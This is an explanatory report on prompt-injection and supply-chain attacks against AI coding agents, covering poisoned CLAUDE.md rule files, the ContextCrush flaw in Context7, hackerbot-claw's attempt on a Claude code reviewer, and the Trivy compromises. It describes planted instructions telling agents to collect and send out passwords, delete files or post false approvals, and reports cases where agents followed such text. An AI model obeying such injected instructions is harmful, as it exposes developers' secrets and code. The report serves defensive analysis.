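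Claude Code named the rule file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it told the developer that it had added no extra checks because the project's CLAUDE.md called for none, and it warned that a malformed input could still cause trouble. The code failed the security test, but a developer who read the message would have known where to look for the problem and which file had caused it.

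The two models on OpenCode rarely named the file in their final messages. They named it far more often in their reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, which developers seldom read. In 18 sessions, the models described the file as an attack in their reasoning, but they mentioned it in the final message in only four of those sessions.

Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code either. In one task, DeepSeek's reasoning identified the file as an adversarial instruction to disregard, but the finished code was still insecure, while the code written without the file was secure. Across the 18 sessions, security was worse than without the file in three and better in two. With only one run per task, some of the worse results were probably due to chance rather than the rule. Developers still need to test the code, whether or not the agent expresses suspicion.

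### Hidden text and plausible conventions

Hidden text is easy to find if someone looks for it, because a simple program can list every invisible character in a file, and rule files rarely need many of them. A bad convention written in plain English is harder to find because it contains no such characters. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra note that malicious instruction files often pass scanners that look for known patterns, because the files are well formed. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that a search for security-related words would also have missed their files.

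Human reviewers have a different problem, because the advice may be right. Many good programs check data once, on entry, and trust it afterwards. That is safe only if the check exists and covers every route in, which a reviewer can't tell from the rule file alone. The advice also resembles the rules around it. *Beyond the Prompt* found general guidelines in 89% of the projects it studied but security guidance in only 34%, so there would often be no security rule nearby that contradicts the bad one. If someone does object, the author can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was an honest opinion about performance.

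The models had similar trouble. DeepSeek's reasoning labeled the insistent version of the file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the version that only recommended the same thing.

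## The Context7 guideline service

Coding agents can fetch rules from an online service while they work. Unlike copying a shared rule file, this leaves no file in the project for a colleague to check. Context7, a popular service of this kind, is an MCP server run by the cloud database company Upstash. Agents use it to look up the documentation of software libraries (packages of ready-made code). In early 2026, the company Noma Security found that anyone could use Context7 to send instructions to other people's agents, and named the flaw ContextCrush.

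### What Context7 does

Libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, so an agent may write code for a version that no longer exists. Context7 gives agents current documentation for thousands of libraries through two read-only tools. The first takes a library's name and returns matching entries, and the second returns passages from the entry the agent chooses. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of agent tools, also listed two tools for Context7 in November 2026, when the project had about 64,300 stars on GitHub.

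Context7 is a guideline lookup service. It does not check the developer's code for flaws or decide what an agent may do. Agents still get safety advice from it, because the documentation of a login or encryption library usually covers how to use the library safely. Awesome Copilot's *Context7*, a shared instruction file for coding agents, directs them to consult the service before writing "security-critical patterns" such as login or encryption code.

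The developer may not notice these lookups. Context7's *Best Practices* recommends adding a standing rule, for instance in CLAUDE.md, so the agent consults the service without being asked. The agent then decides when to look something up and which library entry to use.

### Rules written by library owners

Upstash lets library owners attach rules to their library's documentation. Context7's *Library Owners* describes these as guidelines "that coding agents should follow when using your library". They can be useful, such as when agents keep calling a function that is no longer in the library. One sample rule in the July 2026 version of the page recommended Upstash's own database, so even an honest rule can steer a developer towards a product.

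According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 delivered these rules to agents unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, attach harmful rules and wait for a developer's agent to look it up. In Noma's demonstration, the agent searched for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the attacker and then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup.

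Upstash knew that text from strangers could be dangerous before Noma reported the flaw. *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), which Upstash published two months earlier, describes a detection model that scanned each piece of documentation for injected instructions before the service stored it. The owners' rules evidently received no effective check of this kind. One possible reason is that rules, unlike most documentation, are meant to give an agent instructions, so a detector that looked for instructions would have flagged honest rules too.

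### How two read-only tools could lead to harm

Neither of Context7's tools can delete or send files. The agent did both with other tools it already had. Coding agents can usually read a project's files, run commands and use the network, because their work requires it. In OpenAI's terms, Context7 was the source of the attack and the agent's own tools were the sink. A security reviewer who examined only Context7's tools would have correctly called them read-only, but would have missed what the agent might do with the text they returned.

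The agent also had a reason to believe that text, because the developer had chosen to trust Context7 and the agent received a stranger's rule as a result from Context7's tool. The rule therefore benefited from the reputation of a service that had not written it. The same happens when a security scanner quotes a hostile web page in its report. Context7 went further by inviting strangers to write instructions and presenting them as recommendations.

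Infosecurity Magazine probably overstates the problem when it reports that the agent had no reliable way to tell the harmful commands from the documentation around them. An instruction to send away passwords does not look much like advice about a library, so an agent has some reason to doubt it, although GPT-5.4 followed most of the harmful instructions that Guo and colleagues put in a tool's description. The article names no model and gives no success rate for Noma's attack, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how often.

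### Why popularity badges were weak evidence

For the attack to work, an agent had to ask about the attacker's library or mistake it for a better-known one. Upstash had considered the second possibility in its 2025 post, which gives the example of a copied entry for the web framework Next.js. The copy has the same benchmark score as the original and slightly more pieces of documentation, and its description calls it the most trustworthy source. Upstash responded by marking down copies and adding a reputation score based on factors such as the age of the publisher's account and its numbers of stars, followers and contributors.

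Context7 shows a checkmark beside libraries it considers verified. According to Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7*, a library could earn one by having a trust score of at least 9, by being among the 100 most used with a score of at least 6, or by being claimed by its owner. Claiming a library proves control over it, but an attacker also controls any library they publish.

Context7's requirements for manual verification are stricter and include real users, good documentation and regular maintenance. They still concern quality, and a well-maintained, well-documented library could meet them even if it had one harmful rule. Yet Context7's *Verify Your Library* tells owners that the badge "signals quality and trustworthiness" and improves a library's position in search results.

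Noma's researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity and reputation scores. Even accurate scores reflect the past, so someone who took over an old and popular account would inherit its score. Upstash lets teams restrict their agents to projects with more than 1,000 stars, but this has the same weakness. Teams can also list the projects and organisations they trust, which takes more work but requires someone on the team to decide whether to trust each one.

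### Disclosure and official severity

Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and deployed a fix on 23 February. Noma published its findings on 5 March. The flaw did not receive its number, CVE-2026-75130, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities until 18 August, nearly six months after the fix.

The flaw's official severity is medium. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a score of 6.4 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard severity scale. The security company VulnCheck assigned the score, and NVD had not added its own assessment. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical when Noma disclosed it, and SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants* repeated the word, but neither report cites a score.

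Some later sources do give a score in the critical range. CraftedSignal, a feed of security alerts, lists a 9, and Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) attributes the same figure to NVD. They most likely used an older version of the scale. According to VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, an attacker needs only basic privileges and the victim only has to do something routine. The attack does no damage to Context7 itself but can seriously damage other systems.

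CVSS 4.0 rates those two kinds of damage separately and gives a lower score when only other systems are harmed. Version 3.1 has a single set of damage ratings, so harm to the developer's machine counts in full. Entering the equivalent answers into the 3.1 formula gives 9.0, the lowest score that counts as critical. The same judgement about the flaw can therefore produce either label. Neither score measures the risk a particular agent posed, which depended on whether it could read secrets, delete files and reach the network without asking.

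The official record also lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, and Security Arsenal advises developers to upgrade. But Infosecurity Magazine describes the February fix as a change to Upstash's platform, which stored and distributed the rules. If so, the fix protected developers whichever version they had installed. HOL, which tracks vulnerabilities in AI tools, still listed no fixed version when it checked its sources on 17 November.

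Nobody had found evidence of a real attack when Noma disclosed the flaw, and HOL's November entry did not mark it as known to have been exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody could tell from a stolen key that a documentation lookup had led to the theft, and a developer whose files had disappeared might well have blamed the agent.

### What the filter can judge

The fix added what Infosecurity Magazine calls rule sanitisation, along with other safeguards. In July, Context7's guide for library owners did not mention any check on rules, but by November Context7 had described one. The service checks each new set of rules before using it and rejects rules that "turn the AI agent against the user". Context7's examples are rules to read secrets, send data to an outside destination or run downloaded scripts. If one rule fails, Context7 rejects the whole new set and also removes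 the library's existing rules.

Context7 can be stricter with library names and descriptions, which also reach agents. It accepts no instructions to AI agents in them, since a description only has to explain what the library does. Rules are harder to filter because the filter must let instructions through and assess what each one would do.

That is feasible when a rule plainly asks for something harmful, but much harder when the rule's effect depends on the circumstances. A login library may need the agent to find out where a project keeps its keys, and a backup library has to send data somewhere. If the filter rejected such a rule, the library would also lose any good security advice among its other rules. Conversely, the filter could pass advice to trust internal data, like that in the files Santos de Moura and colleagues planted, because such advice mentions no secrets or outside destination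 and is safe in some programs.

To tell the difference, the filter would need access to the developer's program. Shannon explains that Context7 does not take in users' code or conversations. This is good for privacy, but the service has to approve a rule without information about where agents will apply it.

Context7's descriptions of the filter give no error rates. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 sets of rules are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. It would reject about 100 harmless sets and let one malicious set through. Any agent that asked about the library with the malicious set could then receive those rules, with Context7's reputation behind them.

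Upstash has become more careful about what it promises. In June 2026, Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* claimed that the detection system "ensures" that documentation is safe for people and agents to use. By August, Upstash claimed only that the system "helps keep" it safe. In the project's introduction on GitHub, Upstash also warns that it cannot guarantee the security of documentation contributed by the community.

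Two automated audits after the fix rated the remaining exposure differently. Snyk's *context7* (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that fetches documentation from Context7, because the skill brings outsiders' text into the agent's context. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context7-mcp* (2026) rated Upstash's own skill safe, although it noted the same kind of exposure and found no markers separating the outside text from the agent's instructions.

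### The publisher's library and the user's machine

A library's publisher is usually the best authority on how the library works, including which functions are out of date and what has replaced them. That knowledge gives the publisher no authority over the user's files, passwords or other software. Context7 implies this limit by describing the rules as ones that owners write for agents to follow "when using your library". In February 2026, however, the service did nothing to enforce the limit.

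One remedy would be to replace free text with fixed fields, such as the current version, functions to avoid and their replacements. A field that accepts only the name of a function in the library could not contain an instruction to delete files. Publishers could no longer give more nuanced advice, and a dishonest publisher could still recommend an unsafe function, but only one from its own library.

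Context7 could also keep every rule labeled with its publisher's name and the library it covers. The service already lets a team add its own rules, which only the team's owners and administrators can create. Companies that run Context7 on their own systems can also label content as a standard, a guideline or an example. Those labels help an agent tell official material from informal material, but they do not limit the subjects on which a publisher can give instructions. Attribution matters even more for a newer search feature that combines documentation from up to four libraries into one answer. If a rule lost its publisher's name, an agent might apply it to all four.

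Labels of this kind only inform the model, and models often disregard them. Context7 can't control what an agent does with its answer, but the scaffold can. The scaffold could block the agent from reading secrets or deleting files when the reason for doing so came from a documentation lookup. That would enforce a limit on which subjects each source can give instructions about.

Upstash also sends requests through the same channel. In version 2.3.0 of the server, it added a request to some tool results for the assistant to run a sign-in setup after the user explicitly agrees. The request is legitimate, but as written it relies on the assistant to get that agreement first. A scaffold that always required the user's approval before running a command proposed in a tool result would not need to determine whether the proposal came from Upstash or someone else.

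## False review guidelines given to an AI code reviewer

Context7 let any library owner write rules that it passed to agents. An AI code reviewer can receive a stranger's rules even more directly, if it loads a project's rule file from the same proposed change it is reviewing. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw tried this on ambient-code/platform, an open-source project that used Claude Code to review changes. The account replaced the project's rule file, CLAUDE.md, in two proposed changes, and the second replacement looked like ordinary review guidelines. The reviewer, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the planted rules both times and warned the maintainers.

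### The account and its campaign

hackerbot-claw joined GitHub on 20 February 2026 and described itself as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. It looked for public projects whose workflows (jobs that GitHub runs automatically) would run an outsider's code with the project's own rights. Its targets included projects from Microsoft and Datadog, as well as the security scanner Trivy, whose repository it took over. On 1 March, Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, warned maintainers on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation that the attacks were still going on.

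The two main accounts are *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for StepSecurity, and *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), written for Pillar Security. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Sharma and Cohen agree on what happened at ambient-code/platform but not on how many of the other attacks succeeded.

| Target | Did the attacker's code run, according to Sharma? | According to Cohen? |
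|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Yes | Yes |
| awesome-go | Yes | Yes |
| Akri | Yes | Yes |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Likely | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Likely | Unconfirmed |
| RustPython | Partly | Not covered |
| ambient-code/platform | No, Claude refused | No, Claude refused |

Sharma's post gives the number of breached projects as at least four, at least six and five in different places, while a summary of Cohen's full report confirms three. Datadog was one of the doubtful cases, but Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper have since confirmed in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker ran code in one of the company's workflows and pushed a harmless commit. That makes four projects where the attacker's code is confirmed to have run.

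The accounts also differ on the dates. Sharma dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March, but Cohen places the first attack on 27 February and treats the earlier days as preparation. Cohen ends the campaign on 28 February, as does BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*, which omits the 2 March attempt on RustPython. Hamsen and colleagues used the account's activity log to date the campaign from 27 February to 2 March, which best fits the known attacks.

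InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* calls the attempt on Claude the "first documented AI-on-AI attack". Cohen thinks a person chose the targets and directed a language model that wrote and submitted the changes. The account once pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests automation, but someone seems to have started some of its jobs by hand.

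### The two proposals

The first proposal arrived early on 28 February. It replaced 109 lines of project documentation in CLAUDE.md with friendly, casual instructions for the reviewer to add a hidden note to the project's README file, commit the change and post a comment approving the proposal. According to Cohen, Claude detected the attack within 82 seconds. Claude opened its review with a security warning and explained that if the maintainers accepted the file, every later Claude Code session would load the same instructions.

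The second attempt came 12 minutes later and presented the instructions as standard project policy on how to review changes. Sharma found the model's reasoning in the job's public summary. Claude had loaded the false CLAUDE.md and five genuine guidance files, including the project's security rules. It then read the list of changes, recognised that the false CLAUDE.md came from the proposal itself, and decided to write an honest review. The review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

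The list of changes probably made the attack easier to recognise, because it showed an outsider replacing the project's documentation with instructions to the reviewer. A coding agent that opens a downloaded project usually has no such evidence of who wrote the rule file.

Claude also recommended steps to the maintainers, including closing both proposals, checking the account's other activity and requiring a maintainer's approval for any change to CLAUDE.md. The project later disabled the workflow. The second review quoted the hostile instructions in full, which was a weakness because another agent reading the discussion would encounter them.

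### How an outsider's file became project instructions

GitHub can run a workflow in two ways when an outsider proposes a change. The ordinary way uses the workflow file from the proposal, which the outsider may have altered, so GitHub gives the job read-only access and withholds the project's secrets. The privileged way uses the project's own workflow file and gives the job the project's rights and secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the privileged way as safe by default and useful for jobs such as labelling proposals. The privileged way becomes dangerous when the workflow also fetches the outsider's files and runs them or follows instructions in them.

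The ambient-code workflow ran with privileged access and fetched the outsider's copy of the project. It then had Claude read CLAUDE.md as the master project instructions. The maintainers had in effect given authority to any file with that name in the working folder, and hackerbot-claw controlled that file.

Claude Code's GitHub tool normally runs only for users with write access to the project, but the maintainers had turned off this check for all users. The job logged a warning about this but ran anyway.

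Turning off the check let a stranger start the review. Restoring it would not have been enough, because Claude would have loaded the same false instructions if a maintainer had requested the review. Cohen recommends that reviewers load project instructions from the project's main version instead. Claude would then have seen the attacker's text only as part of the change under review.

### Departures from the documentation

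According to Sharma, Anthropic's official examples ran in the ordinary way, gave the job read-only access to code and never let just anyone start it. The last point is wrong. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reproduces an official example that let anyone start a job for sorting newly reported issues. That job could read code but not change it, so the ambient-code workflow was still riskier. But a developer who had seen the example could reasonably have thought that opening a workflow to everyone was normal.

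Anthropic's written advice was stricter than its example. An early March 2026 copy of its *Security* page called the any-user option a "significant security risk" and said to use it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions. The page did not yet warn against fetching an outsider's files before starting Claude. By June, it told developers to start Claude in the project's own copy and keep any outsider's files in a separate folder.

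A project that follows the documentation gives up some automatic reviews. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that an ordinary workflow on a public project gets no secrets when a change is proposed from an outsider's copy of the project, so the example reviewer it gives only covers changes from people who can already write to the project. To automatically review strangers' work, which it has most reason to be careful with, a project must relax one of the restrictions. The ambient-code maintainers may have relaxed several for this reason.

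Both companies have since made the mistake harder to repeat. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that Claude Code's GitHub tool used to read settings from the outsider's copy and could start programs listed there, so an attacker could run code without persuading the model. Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring the project's own settings before Claude starts.

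In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for fetching code so that it refuses outsiders' proposals in privileged workflows unless the maintainers opt out. The change would probably have stopped the main ambient-code review before Claude started. However, it does not cover workflows triggered by comments, and hackerbot-claw had also posted a comment asking Claude for a review in order to start a second workflow.

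### The permitted tools and the false approval

The workflow limited Claude to a few tools for reading proposals, listing issues and posting comments. Claude could not edit files or make commits, even though the job had permission to change the project's code. Even if the instructions had fooled Claude, it could not have added the note to the README file.

Sharma describes this protection but also writes that Claude's detection was the only defence in the campaign that held. But the campaign never tested the tool limits, because Claude never tried to do what the attacker wanted.

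The limits would not have prevented the false approval, because a reviewer needs permission to post comments, and that permission also covers dishonest ones. Sharma mentions no filter or person checking comments before they appeared, so it seems that only the model's refusal prevented a comment recommending the malicious change.

Such a comment would not have merged the change by itself, and it would not have counted as one of the formal approvals that GitHub can require before a merge. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes an arrangement in which the AI's findings do not count as approval, and a person responsible for the code still has to approve the change. Even so, a busy maintainer might have relied on the comment and looked less closely at the code.

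False approvals are more dangerous when software acts on a reviewer's verdict. *PR Review Gate*, draft documentation from the same project dated April 2026, describes a plan to replace human code review with automated checks. The system would merge an agent's change if it passed an AI review and the project's tests. The plan uses a different reviewer and covers changes by agents working on the project, so the February attack would not have worked on it unchanged. But a false verdict there could put bad code into the project without any person being deceived.

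Datadog's settings already prevented workflows across the company from formally approving or merging changes, regardless of a model's output or an attacker's code. A workflow could still post a misleading comment, but the comment would not count as permission to merge.

A list of permitted tools can also allow more than its author intended. RyotaK found that a command normally used to read issues could also send data to an outside server, and Anthropic then restricted how Claude could use it. By then, RyotaK had reported about 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system. The ambient-code limits were probably enough against the commits that hackerbot-claw requested, but might not have contained a more skilled attacker.

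StepSecurity's product would have done little to prevent the false approval. It can block a workflow's connections to unapproved servers. Sharma writes that every attack in the campaign depended on such a connection, but the attempt on Claude did not need one, because everything the instructions requested would have happened on GitHub. StepSecurity also checks workflows for excessive permissions, which would have been more relevant.

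### How much the refusals show

Claude's refusals were useful to the maintainers because they came with a clear warning. The refusals are weaker evidence of how Claude would handle subtler false guidelines, because a code reviewer has no obvious reason to edit a README file. The second proposal sounded official, but it involved the same kind of unauthorised change.

In ClawSafety, Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false finding that contained no instruction, so a harder test for a code reviewer would be a guideline that affected its judgement without requesting any suspicious action. Santos de Moura and colleagues planted files that were closer to such a guideline.

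hackerbot-claw had made two other attempts on Claude the day before, in a Datadog project where Claude assigned new issues to teams. Both openly told the model to disregard its instructions. One wanted it to label every open issue, and the other wanted it to change the file that determines who must review changes. Claude refused both, but these attempts were even cruder than those at ambient-code/platform.

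Four refusals are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If Claude fell for 30% of such attempts, and each were independent, it would still refuse four in a row about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Either model would probably refuse the first few attempts.

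Claude has failed in similar jobs. RyotaK misled it into publishing credentials from a workflow that sorted new issues. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack that got Claude Code to run an attacker's code while checking whether a software library was secure. The attack worked when Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6 and when it used other models.

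## The two compromises of the Trivy security scanner

hackerbot-claw needed a model's cooperation to succeed against the ambient-code reviewer, and the model refused. The two compromises of the security scanner Trivy, in February and March 2026, depended much less on persuasion. In the first, the attacker was already running code on developers' machines and used it to start AI agents there. In the second, the altered scanner copied passwords and keys itself while still producing normal reports.

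### Why a scanner can reach credentials

Trivy is an open-source tool from Aqua Security that checks code projects, container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and server configuration files for known flaws. Developers can run it as a program or a container image, add it to a GitHub workflow through two ready-made components called trivy-action and setup-trivy, or install it as an extension for the code editor VS Code. The project had about 25,000 stars on GitHub before the attacks, according to *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026).

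A scanner needs to read whatever it checks, and sometimes needs a password to fetch it, but it often has access to far more. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give an example from LiteLLM, the AI software company they run. LiteLLM tested, scanned and published its software in one shared environment. The passwords for publishing new versions were available throughout that environment, so Trivy could read them during its scan though it didn't need them. This arrangement is convenient and causes no trouble unless someone tampers with one of the tools.

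### An editor extension that started AI agents

On 27 February 2026, someone published an altered version of Trivy's VS Code extension, 1.8.12, on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Version 1.8.13 followed a day later. In *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, van der Zee and Burckhardt reported for the security company Socket that both versions contained code missing from the extension's public source.

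The fullest description of what this code did is in *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, a post by grith, a company developing a security product for coding agents. When a developer opened a project, the code tried to start five AI coding agents in the background, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. It turned off their permission checks and gave each agent the same request.

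In version 1.8.12, the request was about 2,000 words long. The attacker presented the job as a forensic investigation of a possible break-in and cited laws on financial reporting and data protection. The attacker asked the agents to collect passwords, keys and other sensitive data and send them through any channel they could find, such as email or chat. In version 1.8.13, the attacker dropped the legal framing and asked the agents to save their findings in a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account.

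The altered versions were available for about 34 hours. Sharma reports that Aqua removed them and revoked the credential the attacker had used to publish them. According to Robert, a former Aqua employee revoked the credential, which may mean that it belonged to someone who had left the company.

Nobody has reported a successful theft through the extension. grith found no evidence of one, and Robert found no public repository with the name the second version would have used. But that search would miss a private or deleted repository, and it doesn't cover data that the first version's agents sent by email or chat. Robert also found no published figure for how many people installed either version.

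The official records differ on which versions were malicious. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026) names only version 1.8.12 and adds that nobody had identified any others. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), published three weeks later, lists both 1.8.12 and 1.8.13. A developer or agent that relied on the first record could have mistaken 1.8.13 for the repaired version, even though nobody had tampered with the record.

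### Requests that appeared to come from the user

The extension started each agent much as the developer would have, so the request arrived as a message from the user. Robert calls the attack prompt injection, but it was not indirect prompt injection, and the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about instructions in tool output did not apply. The attacker also did not present the request as one of Trivy's findings. Trivy's reputation helped the attacker only earlier, when developers installed the extension and allowed it to run code.

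The request had the user's authority and the permission checks were off, so the main remaining obstacle was that the model might refuse to collect passwords and send them away, even when its user asked. Presenting these actions as an investigation gave them a respectable purpose, and the legal references could make a refusal seem irresponsible. This makes the attack closer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The TrapDoor attackers likewise described theft as a security scan, but they put their instructions in rule files, so they also needed agents to accept those files' authority.

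None of these accounts reports how the five agents responded, so there is no evidence that the legal framing helped. The attacker dropped it after a day, perhaps because it had failed, or perhaps only because the attacker wanted a simpler way to get the data out and rewrote the request to suit. grith is inconsistent about whether the framing was dropped. It reports that version 1.8.13 had no compliance framing, but later warns that the request in that version might fool a model into treating the theft as compliance work.

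An attacker who can run code can read files without an agent, but an agent can search an unfamiliar machine and use services the developer is logged in to. Security software may also be less likely to flag a request in plain English than a program written to copy keys.

### When the attacker stole the credential

The public accounts of the February attack are hard to reconcile. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw triggered a vulnerable workflow at 03:28 UTC on 28 February, and someone used the stolen access token 19 minutes later to change Trivy's README file. grith describes a 44-minute takeover that morning that led to both altered extensions. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) also dates the first access to 28 February. But version 1.8.12 appeared on 27 February, so if these dates are right, the attacker published it before stealing the credential needed to do so.

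The maintainers' audit log, as summarised by Robert, largely removes the contradiction.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account that GitHub has since deleted opens and closes a proposed change, which triggers the project's automatic jobs |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Someone begins using the stolen access token |
| 27 February, 12:36 | Someone creates a malicious security advisory in the extension's repository |
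| 28 February, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens and closes a proposed change |
| 1 March, 00:14 | A script begins deleting Trivy's releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | Someone renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place |

The theft therefore probably happened on 27 February, before the first altered extension and hackerbot-claw's own proposal. grith seems to have confused the two proposals, because it gives the number of the first but roughly the time of the second. The takeover lasted about two days, not 44 minutes.

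The maintainers think the deleted account and hackerbot-claw belonged to the same actor, because the country, the software and a fingerprint of the access token all matched. Two attackers who exploited the same workflow could have stolen the same token, so that match is weaker evidence than it seems. The matching country and software make a single actor more likely but don't prove it. hackerbot-claw is therefore probably the source of the altered extensions. grith describes the case as the first in which an AI agent attacked a software supply chain and then used the result against other agents, which is uncertain for the same reason.

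hackerbot-claw left a message claiming that it had revoked the token as soon as it found it. The log makes this hard to believe. Someone had been using the token for about 16 hours by then, and Robert attributes the deletion of the releases, about 20 hours after the message, to the same token.

The malicious security advisory is more directly relevant to agents that rely on safety advice, because an advisory in a project's official repository would look genuine to a person or an agent. Robert does not say what the advisory contained, and none of these accounts mentions anyone acting on it.

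The deletions also stopped many projects from scanning. According to Robert, security pipelines that scanned images with Trivy before deployment halted. The maintainers restored the repository that evening and found no changes to Trivy's source code.

### The altered releases of March 2026

Aqua disclosed the February attack on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. According to Aqua's advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* reproduces, this took several days, and the maintainers did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The advisory describes how the attacker could have kept access by using an old token that still worked to copy the new credentials.

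On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to publish an altered version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also changed trivy-action and setup-trivy, the two components that run Trivy in GitHub workflows. Many workflows request these components by version tag, a label that can be moved to different code. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all seven of setup-trivy's, so a workflow could fetch the altered code on its next run even if its owner had changed nothing.

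The attackers also copied the authors' names, dates and descriptions from the original changes. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered trivy-action tags, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The badge is meant to show that nobody can change a release after its publication. It does not show that the release was safe when published, so it could have made the harmful code look more reliable.

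The malicious code in the workflow components searched more than 50 places for passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, took secrets from the memory of the running job, and sent everything to the attackers in encrypted form. The real scan then ran and produced the expected output. In the altered scanner program, the malicious code ran at the same time as the normal service.

An agent that used Trivy during those hours would therefore have received an ordinary report. Comparing the findings with a second scanner's would not have helped, because they could all have been correct. Training the model to be suspicious of tool output would not have helped either, because the theft required nothing from the agent beyond running the scan. The damage depended on which credentials the scanner could read and whether it could contact an outside server. The attackers could presumably also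 have falsified Trivy's findings, but Aqua reports only theft.

Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC that evening, about three hours after it began. But its advisory lists altered copies of trivy-action as available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more altered versions as container images. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Robert considers Aqua's response reasonably fast until then but slow afterwards. Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products, which receive changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review.

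The malicious code contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for stealing cloud credentials. Aqua notes that someone could have planted the name to mislead investigators, but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. Aqua also treats the February and March compromises as stages of one attack. Access obtained in February evidently made the March compromise possible, but hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP may have been different people, since thieves can sell or share credentials.

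### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

The attackers soon used the stolen credentials to reach other companies. Checkmarx makes KICS, an open-source scanner for the files that describe a company's servers and cloud services. (Aqua's updates mistakenly describe KICS as Aqua's own.) Checkmarx (2026) believes that the Trivy compromise gave the attackers access to its GitHub repositories on 19 March.

Four days later, the attackers altered 35 version tags of the component that runs KICS in GitHub workflows. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that GitHub users could fetch the altered code for about four hours, until shortly after a user raised the alarm. The attackers also published malicious versions of two Checkmarx editor extensions. Hartman later reported that they had altered all 91 tags of a second workflow component, many more than the public reports had suggested.

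The attackers next compromised LiteLLM. Its developers had not pinned their scans to a specific version of Trivy, so a scan ran an altered copy. Dholakia and Jaff believe this copy stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, bypassing the company's normal release process. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

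LiteLLM now runs its tests, security scans and releases in separate environments. A tampered scanner could still report false findings or copy the code it examines, but it would no longer have the passwords for publishing a release.

Checkmarx had more trouble removing the attackers. On 22 April, they used credentials from the March attack to publish another set of malicious files, including a KICS container image and new versions of both editor extensions. On 9 May, someone published a malicious version of Checkmarx's plugin for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. Checkmarx thinks this attacker also used access gained in March. As at Aqua, removing the harmful files had not ended the attackers' access.

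The table gives the approximate time for which each altered item was available.

| Altered item | Date in 2026 | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March | 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, container images | 22 March | 10 hours |
| KICS workflow component | 23 March | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | 40 minutes |
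| KICS container image | 22 April | 28 minutes |
| Checkmarx editor extensions | 22 April | 5 to 8 hours |
| Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins | 9 May | 31 hours |

Compromised code can do a lot of harm even if it is available only briefly. Automated builds fetch new code at all hours, and one build can expose credentials that keep working for months.

### What control of a model gateway could allow

LiteLLM's main product is a gateway between a company's software and the AI models it uses. Agents send their requests to the gateway, which forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider and returns the answers. A gateway like this usually holds the company's keys for those providers.

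The malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway's server, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). One of the two versions also ran the code whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Companies that used the official container image were not affected, because it specified exact versions of its components. Other developers may have installed a malicious version without choosing to install LiteLLM, since some agent frameworks and MCP servers include it as a component.

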